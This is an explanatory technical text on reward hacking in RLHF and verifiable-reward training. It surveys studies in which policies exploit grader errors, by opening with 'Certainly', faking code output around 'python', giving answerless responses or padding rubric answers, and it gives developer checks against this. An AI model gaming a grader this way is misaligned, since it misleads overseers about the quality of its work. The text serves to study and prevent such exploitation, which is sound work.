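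Refreshing the reward model can also backfire. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that a policy can produce poor, high-scoring responses whose feedback then reinforces the reward model's errors. In the paper's small experiments, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality. A related danger is that if the policy pads every response, the reward model can't learn from comparisons between them that padding is bad, which is another reason to keep older comparisons. Gauthier and colleagues propose a penalty based on how each response would change the next reward model. It prevented the collapse with Llama-3.2-1B but has not yet been shown to work with larger models.

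### Training on discovered failures

A developer can also look for the reward model's errors before the policy finds them. Pathmanathan and Huang's method, REFORM, works like this:

1. Train one policy on the preference data and another on the same data with the labels reversed, so that one tends to write good responses and the other bad ones.
2. Have the first policy write a response token by token, choosing among its most probable tokens the one that the reward model scores lowest. The aim is a good response with a low score. Do the opposite with the second policy to get a bad response with a high score.
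3. Keep a good response if it scores below the original rejected response, and a bad one if it scores above the original preferred response.
4. Add these to the preference data with the right labels and retrain the reward model.

They did this for the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%. They tested the reward models on responses with padding, repetition, misspelled words or capitalised words. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report that robustness improved by 35% to 45% on average, although capitalisation was an exception. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Both drops are within the margin of error for 512 test pairs.

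REFORM's weak point is its labels, because no person checked the new responses. The method assumes that the first policy's responses are still good after the search has steered them towards low scores. Language-model judges agreed with the intended label often enough to make the method useful, but human checks on a sample would make it safer. The search also doesn't explain the examples it finds, and Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every failure.

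Policies trained with the reward model corrected by REFORM were about as good as before or slightly less harmful. But the PPO runs used early stopping, so it isn't known whether REFORM delays the point at which quality starts to fall.

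## When the policy exploits errors in a grader

A grader with a reference answer still has to compare it with the response, and a policy can learn to exploit mistakes in that comparison. An LLM judge reads the response as part of its prompt, so the wording can influence the verdict even when the response contains no answer. Some judges accept responses that consist only of punctuation, the opening words of a solution, or a claim that the answer is correct.

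Gupta and Joshi cite average false positive rates of 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1 on such responses. They also describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same short opening phrase, and an experiment in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The graders in both cases had reference answers.

### Random and exploitable errors

If a grader's error depends on a feature of the response, training can teach the policy to produce that feature. The policy can't make a random error more likely by changing what it writes.

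Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer about the Berlin Wall, but also accepts any response that mentions a historian. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers mention one, the false positive rate is 1% and J, the verifier's signal strength, is 0.99, so the verifier looks almost perfect. But if training teaches the policy to mention a historian every time, the false positive rate rises to 100% and J falls to zero.

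Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where a program can check every answer exactly. They added one kind of error at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows the percentage of correct answers to new questions:

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
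| None (starting policy) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Perfect | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

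Random errors lowered Qwen's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, but lowered OLMo's by up to 13.5. Rejecting a common format barely reduced accuracy, because the policies learned to avoid that format. But under the "python" rule, Qwen ended at 0.6% accuracy, far below where it started, compared with 85.6% under the perfect checker.

The two word rules had such different effects because the policy wrote different things along with each word. Under the "Certainly" rule, it opened with the word and then solved the problem much as before. Soon nearly every response earned the full reward, so progress stopped. Under the "python" rule, the policy wrote something like computer code and then made up the code's output, so training reinforced a habit that gave wrong answers.

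Egashira and colleagues measured this with a trigger's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that a perfect checker would give to responses containing the trigger. They trained OLMo with 51 three-word phrases as triggers. With one phrase, which appeared in 12.8% of the starting policy's responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13, accuracy fell to 2%. Another phrase had a similar conditional advantage but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. The policy learned to answer correctly without it and reached 89% accuracy. With a common phrase that had a positive conditional advantage (0.27), accuracy plateaued at 68%.

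The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how much it harmed the policies. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it did worse, perhaps because they learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate. An error that harms one policy can also leave another unaffected. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other two models had no effect on it.

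### Predicting which error a policy will exploit

These errors were planted, and the researchers knew exactly what they were. A real judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer would like to know which one the policy will find. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a simple measure called exposure. A policy can learn a bad pattern only if it sometimes writes the pattern and the judge sometimes accepts it, so they multiply the two rates:

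exposure = N · p · FPR

Here N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the starting policy's responses that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge wrongly accepts it. The result is the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect per step at the start of training.

Take two invented patterns and the 256 responses per step that Lyu and colleagues used:

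| | Pattern X | Pattern Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the starting policy's responses | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share of problems on which the judge accepts it | 90% | 40% |
| Exposure | 0.46 | 2.05 |

The policy writes Y ten times as often as X, so Y earns more than four times as many rewards, and training is likely to reinforce it first. Someone who audited only the judge would conclude that X was the greater danger.

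Exploitation in their 300-step runs began at roughly step 281 / exposure^1.03. This formula gives about step 135 for Y and about step 625 for X alone, long after the runs ended, but the estimate for X extrapolates well beyond the data behind the formula.

#### The experiment

The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on math problems with integer answers. The judge compared each response with the reference answer, and its verdict was the only reward. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 known kinds of response that contain no real answer.

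The policy almost never wrote these patterns on its own; they made up 19 of 174,760 responses. The team therefore fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and its share changed between seeds, so a pattern that the judge readily accepted was common with some seeds and rare with others.

The researchers trained 36 policies with seven judges and counted a pattern as exploited once wrongly accepted responses of that kind had risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs. In all 12, the first exploited pattern had the highest exposure, which is a pattern's frequency multiplied by its false positive rate. It had the highest false positive rate in only 6 runs and the highest frequency in only 2. In 5 runs, it had neither the highest false positive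 rate nor the highest frequency.

Exposure also explains why policies exploited one judge more often than a less accurate one. The more accurate judge classified 97.9% of the policy's ordinary responses correctly, compared with 93.3% for the model it was fine-tuned from. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original model in only one, because the fine-tuned judge accepted several of the patterns far more often. Larger judges are not necessarily less exposed, either. A 35-billion-parameter judge accepted one pattern on 84.7% of problems, while a half-billion-parameter judge that outputs only a verdict accepted each pattern on at most 0.4%, and no policy exploited it.

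Two follow-up experiments tested predictions recorded before training. In six runs, the team added only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two factors gave different predictions. Exposure was right in all six. In four other runs, the team repeated earlier training with a rule that always rejected one pattern. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, while the false positive rate did so in none. Blocking the pattern that the policy had exploited in the earlier training delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps before the policy exploited another one.

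Exposure predicts only which pattern dominates first. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced it. Once the first pattern fills most of a group, its acceptance rate becomes the group average, so only a pattern with a higher rate can still gain.

#### Why hard prompts matter

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, which the starting policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts. There was none in the 12 runs on easy problems, which it had solved five to seven times. The way GRPO computes advantages explains much of this. If the judge accepts a share q of a group of eight, each accepted response gets an advantage of

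√(7(1 − q) / (8q))

Early in training, the judges that policies could exploit accepted about 21% of responses to hard problems and 64% of responses to easy ones. The formula gives 1.8 for hard problems and 0.7 for easy ones, so a wrongly accepted response counted about 2.6 times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Rejected attempts count against a pattern, so on average it becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other responses. Pattern Y's 40% acceptance rate is above the 21% average on hard problems, so training makes it more common there. On easy problems the average is 64%, so training makes it less common. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

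#### How far the result reaches

The policy was small, and the team had to plant the patterns. In the main runs they did this by replacing about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, and the three control runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three fine-tuned policies. A larger policy might find patterns that nobody included in the audit.

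Despite its 6 out of 12, the false positive rate was good at predicting which patterns a policy would exploit at all. It scored 0.937 on this broader question, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while exposure scored 0.974. A developer who can audit only the judge will still learn a lot, but may fix the wrong weakness first.

### Exploiting a rubric

A rubric gives the policy many chances to earn credit it doesn't deserve, and the responses that earn it can look reasonable. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. On medical criteria, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the majority of a panel of three stronger models 82.9% of the time, compared with 92.1% for the strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B.

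The policy trained with the weak medical grader peaked on HealthBench at step 200, scoring 0.293, and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. With the strong grader, the policy kept improving to the last checkpoint and reached 0.316. The weak grader's reward rose throughout, so tracking it would not have revealed the decline.

To see what the policy was learning, the team checked every 25 steps which criteria the policy had newly earned credit for. Under the weak medical grader, the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

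The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size:

- The grader gave full credit for part of a requirement. A criterion might ask for the year the Berlin Wall fell and the reason the border opened, and the response gives only the year.
- It credited something that the response merely implied.
- It accepted a related statement in place of the specific one, such as a remark about the Cold War in general.

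The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same. A better grader therefore seems to reduce the problem without changing its nature.

A better grader also can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. When the panel compared responses using the medical rubrics, it preferred the policy trained with the strong grader to the starting policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained policy gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% depended on being correct or leaving something out.

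This makes the strong grader's HealthBench result less reassuring. HealthBench's own rubrics also mostly reward answers for what they include, so a policy can score higher on it while its answers get worse in other ways. The panel consists of models too, and the team ran each configuration only once.

### When grader errors are harmless

Other researchers have found that training still works well when the grader is unreliable. Plesner and colleagues, for example, reversed the test results for whole groups of responses while training Qwen3-8B to write short Python programs. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average result late in training was within one percentage point of the result without errors, and at 30% it was about two points lower. Given the confidence intervals, the true losses could be somewhat larger.

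With 20% of groups reversed, J is still 0.6, so on average the updates still move the policy in the right direction. The reversals were also redrawn each time, so the policy had no consistent error to exploit. When the same team used a 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.704 and then fell while the judge's reward kept rising. The peak was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.900 with the real tests.

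Zhang makes a stronger argument that grader errors can be harmless, because the errors were real and permanent. Zhang trained one policy on a public set of programming tasks with about three tests each, and another on the same tasks with about 105 tests each. The smaller test suites inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the policy trained with them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suites stayed flat during training, and the policy already made the same kinds of mistakes before training.

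Permanent errors evidently don't always lead to exploitation. But these models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps, so a larger policy or a longer run might behave differently.

#### Errors that many prompts share

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) offer an explanation for the conflicting results. They trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. In some runs every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, and in others many problems shared one. The number of errors in the verifier was the same in every run.

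At the start, 12.8% of the accepted responses were wrong. After training, this fell to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer, but averaged 16.0% when all 64 problems shared one. The shared-answer results ranged from 2% to 56% across seeds. With a larger learning rate, the error rate rose by 60 percentage points when the problems shared a wrong answer, but still fell when each had its own.

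The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer on one problem also makes it more likely on others, while rejecting it makes it less likely. In the simplest version of the analysis, a wrong answer spreads if the share of problems on which the verifier accepts it exceeds the policy's current pass rate. If the verifier accepts it on 40% of problems and the policy passes 60% of the time, the answer becomes less likely overall. This is essentially the condition that separated hard from easy prompts in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, sharing an error across problems made almost no difference.

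A wrong program usually passes the tests for only one task, so the errors in Zhang's experiment resemble the separate errors, but a judge can wrongly accept a response with no answer on almost any question. Li and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis about larger models, and their own model had about 100,000 parameters.

The evidence so far suggests that grader errors do little lasting harm when they are random, when the policy never writes what triggers them, or when the grader accepts each wrong response on only a few prompts. Exploitation is likely when the starting policy already writes something the grader wrongly accepts on many prompts, especially if correct answers are rare. If writing it also interferes with solving the problem, accuracy can collapse. Gupta and Joshi reach a similar conclusion from 58 studies, but of the 46 that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Some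 errors do harm without any trigger, such as those in answer keys that repeat the policy's own mistakes.

### Checks before and during training

Logs of the training reward can't show whether a policy is exploiting errors in its verifier. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove this in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* by comparing two cases with the same verifier, one in which every accepted response is correct and one in which some are wrong. The verifier returns the same rewards in both, so no analysis of the logs can tell the cases apart.

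They also trained a small model to replace digits in a sequence, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The verifier came to accept 99.4% of responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. They then checked a random quarter of the accepted responses in full and added a correction that made the model less likely to repeat the errors they found. Accuracy rose to 95.2%. They had trained the starting policy to produce these errors and knew the true answers, so a real audit would be harder.

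Before training, a developer can do the following:

1. Give the grader responses that contain no answer, on several hundred prompts, and record how often it accepts each kind.
2. Sample a few thousand responses from the starting policy on the hardest training prompts, count each kind and compute its exposure. With 4,000 samples and 256 responses per step, a pattern that never appears has an exposure below about 0.2. The lowest exposure of any exploited pattern in Lyu and colleagues' main runs was 1.92, but a longer run could make a lower value dangerous.
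3. For code, write 16 solutions per task with the starting policy and run the accepted ones through a larger set of tests. In Zhang's experiment, the resulting error rates had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of wrongly rewarded programs on each task during training.
4. Repair the errors that recur across many prompts first, then repeat the audit, since the policy may exploit the next one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, two repairs that removed equally many errors led to accuracies 8 points apart at one learning rate and 38 points apart at another.

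It also helps to reject any response without a final answer before the judge sees it. This rule would have blocked all the patterns in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, because none included a boxed answer. However, a policy might learn to put the same text in the box.

During training, the independent score recommended for any reward model is still the main safeguard. Three further checks target grader errors:

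1. Every 25 steps or so, have a person or a stronger grader check a random sample of accepted responses, especially those that satisfy a criterion for the first time.
2. Look for a sudden fall in length or a growing share of near-identical responses. Both can happen when a pattern with no answer takes over.
3. With a rubric, also compare the policy's responses with the starting policy's without showing the judge the rubric.

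Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign for rubrics that takes fewer resources to measure. They put the rubric in the policy's own prompt, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable those responses were without it. This gap narrows as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. In all four main runs, the gap was narrowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The gap is therefore a useful signal to stop and check, but it can't show which responses are wrong.

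If a trusted checker is too expensive to use at every training step, using it at some of them can help. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using it at one step in ten was enough to overcome most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. Even then, the policies usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work, so the problem may return if a developer goes back to using only the faulty checker.
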